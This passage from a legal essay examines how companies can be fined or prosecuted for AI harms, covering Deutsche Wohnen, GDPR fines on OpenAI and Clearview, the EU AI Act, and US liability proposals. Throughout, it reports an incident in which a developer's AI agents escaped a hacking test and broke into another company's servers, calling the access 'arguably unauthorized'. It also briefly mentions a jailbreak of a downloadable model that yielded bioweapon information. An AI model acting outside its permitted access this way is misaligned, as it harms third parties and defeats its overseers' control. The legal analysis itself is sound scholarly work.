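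The offence would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It applies only to systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as safety components in regulated products and some systems used in recruitment, policing or critical infrastructure. A research model taking a hacking test is unlikely to qualify, and copying code and customer data would not usually endanger anyone's life. The offence fits the dosing system better, because software that calculates a patient's doses can count as a regulated medical device. If the system reached a hospital in Milan with a known decimal error and advice not to check the doses, prosecutors could act before a child died.

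Prosecutors would still need a human offender. Rinaldini thinks article 8 may be particularly important for AI, since many people and several companies may develop, supply, configure and supervise the same system. If one of the testers was grossly negligent and nobody can tell which, the developer can be liable. But if the testers, the sales team and the executives each made a small mistake, there may be no gross negligence and therefore no offence. Prosecutors would then have to argue that a senior person was grossly negligent in not requiring a proper safety check when they could have.

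Rinaldini worries more about the opposite risk, that courts will treat any serious AI failure as proof of gross negligence. Even careful developers have trouble predicting how a complex system will behave, and she points out that Italy's constitution makes criminal responsibility personal.

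## Deutsche Wohnen and fines under European data and AI law

Italian prosecutors can use the country's new AI safety offence against a company only if a human being, even an unidentified one, was at least grossly negligent. Regulators may not need any such person to impose an administrative fine under EU law. The EU's highest court considered this question in Deutsche Wohnen, a case about a Berlin landlord that kept tenants' documents for too long.

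### The landlord's archive

Deutsche Wohnen is a listed property company whose group owns about 163,000 homes. Its electronic archive held tenants' payslips, bank statements, tax records and health insurance data. The archive had no way of deleting documents the company no longer needed, according to a statement by Berlin's data protection authority (BlnBDI, *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)*, 2026).

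The authority's inspectors discovered this in June 2017 and told the company to delete such documents by the end of the year. Deutsche Wohnen replied that it could not do so for technical and legal reasons, and later said it would introduce a new system. On 25 May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, began to apply. When the inspectors returned in March 2019, the company had shut down the old archive but had not yet moved the data.

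In October 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Wohnen 14,385,000 euros for intentionally failing to arrange regular deletion of tenants' data. It added 15 fines of between 3,000 and 17,000 euros for keeping particular tenants' data unnecessarily. It did not accuse any particular manager or employee.

### Section 30

German authorities usually fine companies under section 30 of the Act on Regulatory Offences. The section applies when a leading person, such as a board member or a senior manager with supervisory powers, commits a crime or a regulatory offence that breaches the company's duties or is meant to enrich it. *Verteidigung von Unternehmen gegen Geldbussen*, an article by defence lawyers, explains that the offender is always a human being and the law only attributes the offence to the company. If the wrongdoer is more junior, authorities may be able to use section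 130, which makes it an offence for the owner of a business to fail, intentionally or negligently, to supervise it properly, if proper supervision would have prevented the breach or made it more difficult.

The Berlin Regional Court stopped the case in 2021. It held that only a human being can commit a regulatory offence, and that the authority had to establish that a leading person had committed one. On the court's reading, section 30 is at level 2 of the individual requirement.

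Germany's data protection authorities thought this would make large companies very hard to fine. DSK (2023), a paper by their joint conference, argued that EU lawmakers had created a purely administrative penalty, while German tradition treats such fines as a special kind of criminal law. Stiftung Datenschutz (2023) quotes the conference's warning that a manager's organisational fault becomes harder to prove as a company grows. English prosecutors have had the same problem with the identification rule.

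The German government interpreted its own law more broadly. It told the EU court that sections 30 and 130 allow an "anonymous" fine, which would be level 3 because the authority does not have to identify the offender. Berlin's higher court, which had to decide the appeal, did not think this solved the problem, because failures of supervision were often impossible to prove. It asked the EU court whether the GDPR lets a country require an identified person for a fine, and whether a company can be fined without any fault.

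### The two holdings

On 5 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* that national law may not make a GDPR fine on a company depend on attributing the infringement to an identified individual.

The Court reasoned that most duties under the GDPR fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and that the definition expressly includes companies. The regulation also sets out the conditions for a fine in detail, so member states may add procedural protections, such as a right to go to court, but not further conditions for liability. It added that requiring authorities to identify a responsible individual before fining a company would make the law uneven across Europe and weaken the deterrent.

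The second holding, which favoured the company, was that a regulator can impose a fine only if the controller infringed the GDPR intentionally or negligently. The German, Estonian and Norwegian governments had argued that countries could choose to fine companies without proof of fault. The judges pointed out that the GDPR requires regulators to consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent, and does not mention liability without wrongdoing. They added that lawmakers had not thought fines without fault necessary for a high level of data protection.

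Both sides could therefore claim to have won. The Berlin authority says the court confirmed its practice of fining companies directly, while Latham & Watkins, which defended Deutsche Wohnen, emphasises the rejection of strict liability in *Berlin Regional Court I Largely Overturns Multi-Million Euro GDPR Fine* (2026).

### Negligence without a negligent employee

The court took its test of fault from EU competition law. A company is at fault if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not it realised that it was breaking the GDPR. Its management need not have done anything or even known about the infringement. The company is also liable for infringements by anyone acting on its behalf in the course of its business, not only by its managers.

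Suppose a chain of dental clinics keeps former patients' X-rays for decades. A contractor built the archive without a delete function because nobody asked for one. The lawyers wrote a deletion policy and assumed the technical staff would apply it, while the technical staff assumed the clinics deleted their own files. Each of them made at most a small mistake. The chain has still breached its duty, and since it wrote the policy, it could not have been unaware that it had to delete the files. A regulator can therefore find the chain negligent without deciding which of these people was at fault.

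The requirement still protects some companies. If the chain had bought reputable software, tested the delete function and kept checking it, but a hidden defect had preserved copies of the X-rays, the chain would have a good argument that it could not have known about them. Under strict liability, that argument would be irrelevant to guilt.

This is effectively level 4, because the duty belongs to the company and an employee who forgets to delete a file usually commits no offence. Critics doubt that the fault requirement adds much. Clyde & Co's *GDPR fines* (2023) calls the threshold low. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, sets out the argument that an infringement by staff shows that monitoring was defective, for which management is directly responsible. If a regulator may always reason that way, there is little difference between negligence and strict liability.

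GDPR fines can reach 20 million euros or four per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The court also held that regulators must calculate the percentage from the turnover of the whole economic group, so a developer can't lower the maximum by putting its European business into a small subsidiary.

### The fine after the ruling

In January 2024 the higher court in Berlin applied the ruling and held that the authority did not have to name a responsible individual in its notice, as Hogan Lovells explains. It sent the case back to the regional court, which had never examined whether Deutsche Wohnen had broken the law.

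On 9 June 2026 that court found that it had, but reduced the fine to 900,000 euros, about six per cent of the original. According to the Berlin authority, the judges thought the company could reasonably have protected former tenants' data better and deleted it in time. Lauwereys (2026) reports in *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction* that they credited the company for cooperating and working on a technical solution. The company's lawyers add that it had spent more than four million euros on the new system before the GDPR applied, and that nobody outside the company had obtained the data. The judges still believed that a project begun in 2016 could have finished sooner.

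MLex's *Deutsche Wohnen's 2019 GDPR fine cut from €14.5m to €0.9m* (2026) reported that both sides could still appeal. By then, the dispute over whether the law required a human culprit had for years delayed the question of whether the company had been careless, much as the dispute over double imputation delayed the Petrobras case.

The CJEU interpreted only the GDPR, so section 30 still governs other German company fines. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a server in Frankfurt, a German authority could fine the company for the hacking itself only if a leading person had committed an offence or there had been a failure of supervision under section 130. The GDPR might help if the agents had copied Europeans' personal data. The regulator would not have to identify a culprit, but it would have to show that OpenAI was the controller, and the company would reply that it had never decided to process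 that data.

### Data protection fines on AI developers

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed the best-known fine on an AI developer. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 it ordered OpenAI to pay 15 million euros over ChatGPT and to run a six-month public information campaign. It made five accusations:

- OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data before it began.
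- Its privacy policy did not tell people enough.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not notified the Garante of a data breach on 20 March 2023.
- It had not carried out an earlier information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

All five concern what the company failed to do, and the Garante did not have to find out which engineer or lawyer should have done it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described the fine as the first on generative AI under the GDPR.

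The Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong regulator had made it. A company with its main European office in one EU country normally answers to that country's authority for data processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish regulator recognised its Dublin subsidiary as its main European office on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that were already complete. The judge held in Tribunale di Roma (2026) that the Garante should have handed over any case it had not yet decided, because otherwise a court would have to examine the details of each infringement to learn which authority could punish it.

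The judge never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) says that in practice "it amounts to a defeat on the merits". PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* argues that European enforcement has a structural weakness, because a developer can change its regulator during an investigation by opening an office elsewhere.

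When the Rome court ruled, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The same month, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had infringed the GDPR, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The second holding in *Deutsche Wohnen* can therefore determine whether a very large fine stands.

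Regulators have achieved more with orders and negotiation than with fines. Within weeks of the Garante's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced age checks, a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training. In 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts, which delayed the training by almost a year. X agreed the same year to stop using such posts to train Grok, after the authority went to court.

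### Fines under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is three per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). National regulators handle most other AI systems.

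An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed some of the rules and added others. As of December 2026, the higher of the two maximum amounts applies. For small companies the lower one applies, unless they are fined for breaking the duties of general-purpose model providers.

| Rules | Maximum fine | Who imposes it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | €15 million or 3% of turnover | The Commission, through its AI Office | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
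| Banned uses, such as manipulating people or some social scoring | €35 million or 7% | Mainly national regulators | In force, with two new bans since 2 December 2026 |
| Labelling of chatbots and deepfakes | €15 million or 3% | Mainly national regulators | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems used in areas such as recruitment and policing | €15 million or 3% | Mainly national regulators | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
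| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as some medical devices | €15 million or 3% | Mainly national regulators | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Before fining the provider of a general-purpose model, the Commission is expressly required by article 101 to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also fine a provider that withholds documents, refuses access to its model for an evaluation, or ignores an order to correct a problem. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026) confirms that the Commission has exclusive power over these providers, so section 30 and similar national rules can't interfere.

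The fault requirement for fines by national regulators is less clear. Like the GDPR, article 99 lists whether an infringement was intentional or negligent among the factors to consider, and Latham & Watkins argue that *Deutsche Wohnen* offers guidance for the AI Act too. But article 99 requires member states to lay down their own rules on penalties within the Act's terms. A country might argue that this lets it fine a company only if an identified manager committed an offence. The CJEU would probably be sceptical, since it thought that such a condition weakened deterrence, but its first holding relied partly on the GDPR leaving countries no discretion.

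### What the AI Act could have done

Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). In the example of the three teams that each knew one dangerous fact about a test, the Commission could ask whether the provider had assessed the risk properly. It would not have to add the teams' knowledge together or infer that the company intended a break-in. A provider with all three facts in its own files could hardly say that it had no means of knowing about the risk.

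The Hugging Face break-in would still be a difficult case. It happened about three weeks before the Commission's fining powers began. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. An AI developer's most dangerous tests may therefore take place before the main duties apply. The Commission would have a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, if OpenAI had already put that model on the European market.

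The Commission also has to find out what happened. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The new bans would make a case like the one over Grok's sexualised images easier to prove. French prosecutors investigating X need to show that somebody at the company knew what was happening. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, a provider may not market a system that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The bans cover systems intended for that purpose. They also cover any system whose provider lacks reasonable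 and adequate safeguards, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible. A regulator can compare the safeguards with the state of the art, without asking what the chief executive knew. But the bans have applied only since 2 December, so they do not cover the images that prompted the Paris investigation.

### Paying the fine as a cost of business

Diffuse harm is easier to punish with an administrative fine than with any criminal charge described so far, partly because a fine accuses the company of less. A regulator that fines a developer for inadequate risk assessment does not accuse it of killing or robbing anyone. The families of the dead at Mariana wanted a court to convict somebody, and a finding of inadequate risk assessment would probably not have satisfied them.

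Companies may also treat fines as a business expense. Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of 40 billion euros considers skipping three months of safety tests to release a model before its rivals. It expects the head start to earn two billion euros. The maximum fine for a general-purpose model is three per cent of turnover, or 1.2 billion. Even if the maximum fine were certain, the developer would still profit from skipping the tests. If it thought the chance of that fine was one in ten, the expected fine would be only 120 million.

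Deutsche Wohnen's final penalty raises a similar doubt. It was about 5.50 euros for each home, less than a quarter of what the company had spent on its new archive before the GDPR applied. A landlord that had spent nothing would probably have received a larger fine, because the judges gave Deutsche Wohnen credit for its efforts. But unless that fine were much larger, delaying could still have cost the landlord less than complying.

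Criminal courts do not always punish more severely than regulators, though. PG&E paid 3.5 million dollars for 84 deaths, a tiny fraction of what the Commission could demand from a large developer for poor risk management. The AI Office can also order a provider to correct a model or take it off the market. Such orders are harder to budget for than fines, and losing European customers for six months could cost the imaginary developer more than the fine. OpenAI's quick response to the Italian ban suggests that these orders may be the more effective threat.

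### Clearview AI

Both threats depend on the company having something to lose in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, has collected more than 60 billion photographs from the internet and sells police forces and other customers a service that identifies people by their faces. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it about 100 million euros in total, and several have banned its practices. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, Clearview ignored those decisions and did not challenge them.

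Clearview has argued that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no presence in the EU and offers no services there. The Dutch authority replied that Clearview's database includes European citizens, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Facial Recognition Firm Clearview AI Hit with Criminal Complaint in Austria* reports. That may be right, but it doesn't help anyone collect the money, because a European regulator cannot seize a bank account in New York and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. Clearview appealed only in Britain, where the dispute over jurisdiction was about to return to a lower tribunal in October 2025.

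On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers under section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act, which punishes certain deliberate misuses of personal data. The GDPR allows member states to add such criminal penalties. noyb says the executives could face prison, especially if they travel to Europe, and that prosecutors can use EU-wide procedures. Its founder, Max Schrems, said "we even run cross-border criminal procedures for stolen bikes". The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) presented the complaint as a test of whether criminal enforcement can succeed where fines have struggled.

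The criminal complaint seeks to hold individual managers liable. The CJEU had ruled that regulators can fine a company without identifying the person at fault, but the Clearview case then showed that such a fine can be easy to ignore. A manager who wants to travel to Europe may care more about an arrest warrant than the company does about an unpaid fine. However, prosecutors would have to prove individual guilt, and a prosecution would do little against managers who never leave the United States unless the American authorities agreed to extradite them.

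That proof may be unusually easy to find at Clearview, because its managers deliberately built the business on collecting the photographs. Nobody at OpenAI, by contrast, is known to have chosen the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that caused harm through many small mistakes could also ignore a fine, and Austrian prosecutors might then have nobody to charge.

Most leading AI developers sell to Europeans, so fines are easier to enforce against them than against Clearview. When OpenAI asked the Rome court to suspend its fine in 2025, the judge agreed on condition that it provide a guarantee for the full 15 million euros, which it did. Clearview's case is therefore more relevant to a developer with no European business, such as a foreign laboratory whose agents escape during a test.

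### Criminal in all but name

Defenders of the German approach object that a fine of several per cent of worldwide turnover is in substance a criminal punishment. The European Court of Human Rights has held since *Engel* (1976) that, in deciding whether a penalty is criminal, the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty matter more than the label a state gives them. In *Menarini* (2011) it applied this to a fine of six million euros for breaking competition rules. It held that the company was entitled to the protections of a fair criminal trial, but that a regulator could impose the fine if an independent court could review the whole decision.

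The objection is persuasive when applied to the AI Act. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can investigate a provider and evaluate its model, and the Commission then decides guilt and sets the fine. A company is at fault whenever it should have known better, which is a low threshold for a fine that could exceed a billion euros. Accused companies can reasonably ask for strong proof, access to the evidence and a court that examines the facts afresh.

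Courts have provided some of this protection. They cut Deutsche Wohnen's fine by 94 per cent and annulled those against OpenAI and Amazon. But each company had to litigate for more than a year, and Deutsche Wohnen for more than six. A small developer might not have been able to afford such long litigation.

But the objection does not justify requiring an identified culprit, because the presumption of innocence and the right to a fair hearing belong to the accused, which in these cases is the company. An English company charged under the Health and Safety at Work Act has the protections of a criminal trial, and prosecutors do not have to name an employee either.

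## Proposals to charge AI developers without a human offender

A European regulator can fine an AI developer for poor risk management without looking for a culprit, but the fine does not treat the developer as guilty of what its software did. Some Americans want courts to be able to convict a developer of a crime even if nobody on its staff committed one. Two legal writers have proposed ways to do this, two senators have put forward a bill, and Florida's attorney general has announced a plan.

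None of these proposals could now lead to a conviction for the Hugging Face break-in, because the US Constitution forbids punishing an act under a criminal law passed afterwards. The break-in is still a good test of them, because OpenAI's agents did something that would plainly have been a crime if people had done it, and no published evidence suggests that an employee intended it.

### An AI as an employee

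American companies are liable for their employees' crimes, but software is not an employee. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis points out that liability also depends on somebody's act, and that in law only people act. If a trader at an investment firm places fake orders to push up a share price, both the trader and the firm have manipulated the market. If the firm's trading software learns to do this by itself, no person has placed the orders to deceive anyone, and the firm may escape liability. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis warned that companies would become increasingly immune to civil and criminal liability as they handed work from employees to algorithms.

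His remedy in *Employed Algorithms* is to treat some software as staff. A company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls and benefits from it. When that algorithm causes harm, the company would be liable just as if a human employee had caused it. Prosecutors could use the existing rules about employees, so Congress would not need to write a new offence for every kind of harm. The justification is the usual one for holding employers liable for their workers, that the company is in the best position to correct them.

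OpenAI could object that the break-in happened because it had lost control of its agents. But an employer doesn't have to control everything an employee does. A delivery firm still employs a driver who ignores the planned route. OpenAI chose the agents' task, gave them their tools and kept the power to shut them down. It also benefited from the test, which it ran to learn what its models could do. A prosecutor would have a good argument that the agents were working for OpenAI when they entered Hugging Face's servers.

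The proposal suits American federal law, under which a crime by even the lowest-ranking employee can make the company guilty. It would achieve less in England, where a company answers for a hacking offence only if a senior manager committed it. An AI with the legal status of a junior employee would not count as a senior manager.

### Whether an AI can have a state of mind

Federal hacking law also requires an intention to enter without permission. Diamantis (2019) proposed that a company using algorithms in employees' roles should count as having the same state of mind as a company whose employees behave in the same way. He does not claim that an AI can intend anything, and wrote that lawmakers would not accept "robot minds". Under his proposal, a court considering the July break-in would imagine a firm whose 700 employees had spent a weekend copying files from another company's servers,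 and would surely conclude that the firm had meant to get in.

The difficulty is that OpenAI could not disprove this conclusion with evidence of what anyone intended, because the law would assign the intention without the prosecution claiming that it existed in anybody's mind. By contrast, when jurors infer from a crowbar that a man meant to steal, he can prove them wrong by showing that he had locked himself out of his own house.

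Diamantis could reply that the law has always assigned intentions to companies. In 1909 the Supreme Court attributed a manager's purposes to the railway for which he had paid illegal rebates. But that manager had a purpose, and the Court only had to decide whether to treat it as the railway's. With the AI agents, a court would also have to supply the purpose, because no person had one.

The agents' written reasoning, such as the remark that the access was "arguably unauthorized", might supply part of the missing proof. The defence would answer that a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its behaviour, and that writing about permission does not show that the software understood it.

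Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, raises two further problems. A pattern of behaviour may be hard and expensive to prove. It would be clear if 700 agents took part in an attack, but if an AI gives one patient one fatal dose, investigators can find a pattern only if they can run the same version many times. The rule also takes no account of a company's precautions. Suppose two developers run the same hacking test. One uses isolated machines with an automatic cut-off, but an agent escapes through a hardware flaw unknown to the industry. The other connects its agents to the office network. If agents from both tests rob the same bank, both developers are guilty of the same intentional crime, although a judge could fine the careful one less.

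In his 2023 essay *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis listed criteria for any rule that holds companies liable for algorithms, including good outcomes for victims and a realistic chance of adoption. He found that most available liability models did not meet them.

### Failing to prevent harm by an AI

Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, proposes a new offence. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system and that the system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold. They would not have to prove that the AI knew or intended anything. Using the system inside the company would count as deployment. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent its AI from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or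 encouraging it.

He modelled the offence on Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, but removed the requirement for a human fraudster. His rule is level 4 because there is no underlying offence to prove. The company is accused of its own failure, so the court does not have to decide what an agent was thinking. He gives no scale of fines, but argues that a conviction could support orders to withdraw a model, withhold one of its abilities, or build a compliance programme under supervision.

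The clause on internal use would be decisive in the Hugging Face case, because it covers research models that a developer never releases. The main duties in the European Union's AI Act may not cover such models. The obstacle is the harm threshold, since nobody was hurt. A threshold of one death, or of 100 million dollars in damage, would exclude the break-in. A threshold low enough to include the break-in might also cover a chatbot whose bad tax advice ruins a small business.

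If the threshold were met, the trial would be about OpenAI's safeguards. The company would point to its attempt to block internet access and the weaknesses it had fixed, while prosecutors would point to the agents' earlier escapes and the alert that did not stop the test. OpenAI might add that Anthropic, Meta and Google had similar incidents, much as P&O relied on common practice among ferry operators. Slabe thinks a criminal court should decide whether such precautions were reasonable, which no court can do at present.

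The requirement that the defendant both developed and deployed the system fits some cases poorly. A refinery that puts somebody else's AI in charge of its valves has not developed it, so it would not commit the offence, however careless it was. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has deployed it, but can't supervise it afterwards. 葉 (2026) mentions in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report on the Senate bill, that the British security firm Mindgard got round the safeguards of Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, and obtained dangerous information about biological weapons. If a criminal used such information, the developer's defence would have to rest almost entirely on what it did before release.

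### Who has to prove the precautions

Slabe describes his proposed offence as negligence with the burden of persuasion reversed. The reversal can change the verdict. If jurors think there is a 40 per cent chance that a developer's precautions were reasonable, they must acquit in an ordinary prosecution for negligence, because they have a reasonable doubt about the developer's guilt. Under Slabe's rule they must convict, because the developer has not shown that its precautions were more likely than not reasonable.

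American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), however, the Supreme Court let a state make a murder defendant prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, because this was a separate defence and not an element. Slabe's offence has the same form. The Court also said that there were limits on a legislature's power to turn elements into defences, and a defendant would argue that carelessness is essential to this offence. English judges have been willing to accept a reversed burden of proof in the regulation of business. In 2002 the Court of Appeal upheld a similar burden on employers in the Health and Safety at Work Act, partly because an employer knows what it did to keep people safe.

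Slabe gives much the same reason, that the company holds the evidence, as it largely does in the Hugging Face case. But prosecutors can subpoena documents, and an American company has no privilege against incriminating itself, so the location of the evidence does not prove that the burden of proof must shift to the company. The stronger argument for shifting it is that some records were never made. If a developer never wrote down why it considered a test safe, the missing record helps the developer when the prosecution has the burden and hurts it when the burden is its own.

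A small developer that took sensible precautions but recorded them badly would also lose. A milder version would avoid this by requiring the company only to produce some evidence of reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it had not taken them.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Hawley and Murphy would change the hacking law itself. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover two kinds of defendant, according to 葉:

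- Operators, who run AI agents, would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would be liable if they did not put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that their agent was capable of it.

OpenAI was both developer and operator, since it was running its own agents. Whether it committed the operator's offence could depend on how one word is read. If the operator must know that the agent is going to hack somebody, OpenAI would be acquitted on its own account of the facts, because its staff believed they had confined the agents. If it is enough to run an agent knowingly and be reckless about the damage, the decision to restart the tests on 7 July is strong evidence against the company. Hawley has described the bill in the second way. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability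 for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he wants AI firms to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. He also called OpenAI's test "reckless" in a letter to the company, quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The developer's offence fits better. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it knew that they might be able to. Prosecutors would not need to combine what several teams knew, or find anyone who wanted a break-in. The burden of proving that the safeguards were unreasonable would stay with them. The words "should have known" also cover a developer that never considered the danger, which recklessness does not. A developer could fairly complain that nobody has defined reasonable safeguards for a test of this kind. The judge who acquitted Samarco in 2024 refused to invent a standard of good organisation after the event, and a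 court might hesitate here for the same reason.

The bill would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general act against operators and developers. If the states' power includes criminal charges, states could charge companies that federal prosecutors might not, because the Justice Department has told its prosecutors to generally pursue companies only when they can also charge an individual. Murphy said that companies and executives should both be punished, and that executives might go to jail. Executives would be easiest to charge if they had personally approved a test or refused to pay for a safeguard.

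Hawley announced the bill on 29 September 2026, and Graham reported two days later that the senators had introduced it. The bill's prospects are doubtful. Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee stressed competition with China. On the day he announced the bill, the White House published a safety commitment by AI executives that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules.

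Hawley's GUARD Act, a narrower bill, has made more progress. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, with votes from both parties. It would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

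### Florida and the university shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A year later, Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reading conversations between ChatGPT and the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, according to State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*. The state also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and did not deal with internal warnings.

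Florida treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as a principal, as guilty as the person who carries it out. Uthmeier, the attorney general, said that if the chatbot were a person, prosecutors would charge it as a principal in first-degree murder. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports that he admitted to being in "uncharted territory". His argument puts a person in the AI's place, as Ohm does by replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", and it fails for the same reason. Florida requires an accomplice to intend the crime, but the chatbot is not a person, and nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting.

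Investigators nevertheless looked for individuals, asking OpenAI for charts of its executives, department heads and senior managers and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT, as they stood on three dates between March 2024 and the day of the shooting (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). These records could show who was responsible for safety when the model gave its answers. If a manager had ignored warnings about violent users, prosecutors might consider a charge of causing death by negligence, as Ramsey did with PG&E. Unlike in the PG&E case, which involved a worn hook, they would have to explain why the gunman's own decision did not break the link between the company's carelessness and the deaths.

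On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a law to avoid these problems. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that companies would be liable when an AI product they own, control or distribute takes part in a crime, and that this would include companies with "practical control" over the product's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and a ban on doing business in Florida. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that Uthmeier's office did not publish the full wording. It is therefore unclear whether a company that took every reasonable precaution would have a defence.

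Without one, the proposal would be the harshest of the four. A chatbot that explains to a novelist how poisons work might give the same answer to a murderer. The word "distributes" might also cover an app store that has no control over the model's behavior. Uthmeier responds that "AI is not a silent tool", because it picks the time and place and walks somebody through the plan (MLex, *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says*, 2026). That is a good reason to treat a chatbot differently from a library book, but a weaker reason to ignore how hard the company tried to prevent such help.

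The plan would probably not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because it is about software that helps with a crime and there was no human criminal to help. Uthmeier has also spoken of chatbots that "break the law" themselves. A statute that said software could commit a crime might cover the agents, but Florida would still need some connection to a break-in by a Californian company's software.

| | AI as employee | Failure to prevent harm | Hawley–Murphy bill | Florida plan |
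|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI must do | Commit the forbidden act while the company controls it and benefits from it | Cause harm above a set threshold | Cause damage or loss by hacking | Take part in a crime |
| Company's fault | Inferred from the AI's behaviour | None for prosecutors to prove | Recklessness by operators, inadequate safeguards by developers | Not yet clear |
| Defence | None for good precautions | Reasonable precautions, which the company must prove | Prosecutors must prove that safeguards were inadequate | Not yet clear |
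| Penalty | That of the existing offence | Not fixed; could include withdrawing a model | Existing penalties for hacking | Fines, payments to victims, monitoring, suspension |
| Hugging Face break-in | Conviction if the court accepts an assigned intention | Depends on the threshold, then on the safeguards | Good prospects against OpenAI as developer | Probably fails |

### Who pays the fine

The objection that fines fall on shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong is stronger for some AI developers than for a mining company. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, so part of the loss might fall on a charity. A developer that spends more than it earns might also pay the fine out of its safety budget.

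In 1981 the American law professor John Coffee proposed an "equity fine", under which a convicted company issues new shares to a fund for victims. Existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company, but the company keeps its cash. A developer worth 200 billion dollars could pay a fine of two billion by issuing new shares worth about one per cent of the company, without dismissing anyone.

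Slabe accepts that a company's punishment falls on its shareholders and officers, and regards this as its purpose. He expects few convictions under his offence and hopes that the threat will change how developers behave. Orders about the model may achieve more than fines, because withdrawing a model removes the danger as well as costing shareholders money. The effect on shareholders is not a reason to prefer civil lawsuits to prosecution, because shareholders pay damages too.

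### Damages without a criminal label

Gabriel Weil, another American law professor, would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they had been. He compares developing the most advanced models to keeping wild animals. A tiger's owner pays for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was excellent. Under this rule, a developer has a reason to look for precautions that are not yet standard, because it must pay even for accidents that ordinary care would not have prevented. Under a negligence rule or Slabe's offence, a developer has no such reason once its precautions are reasonable.

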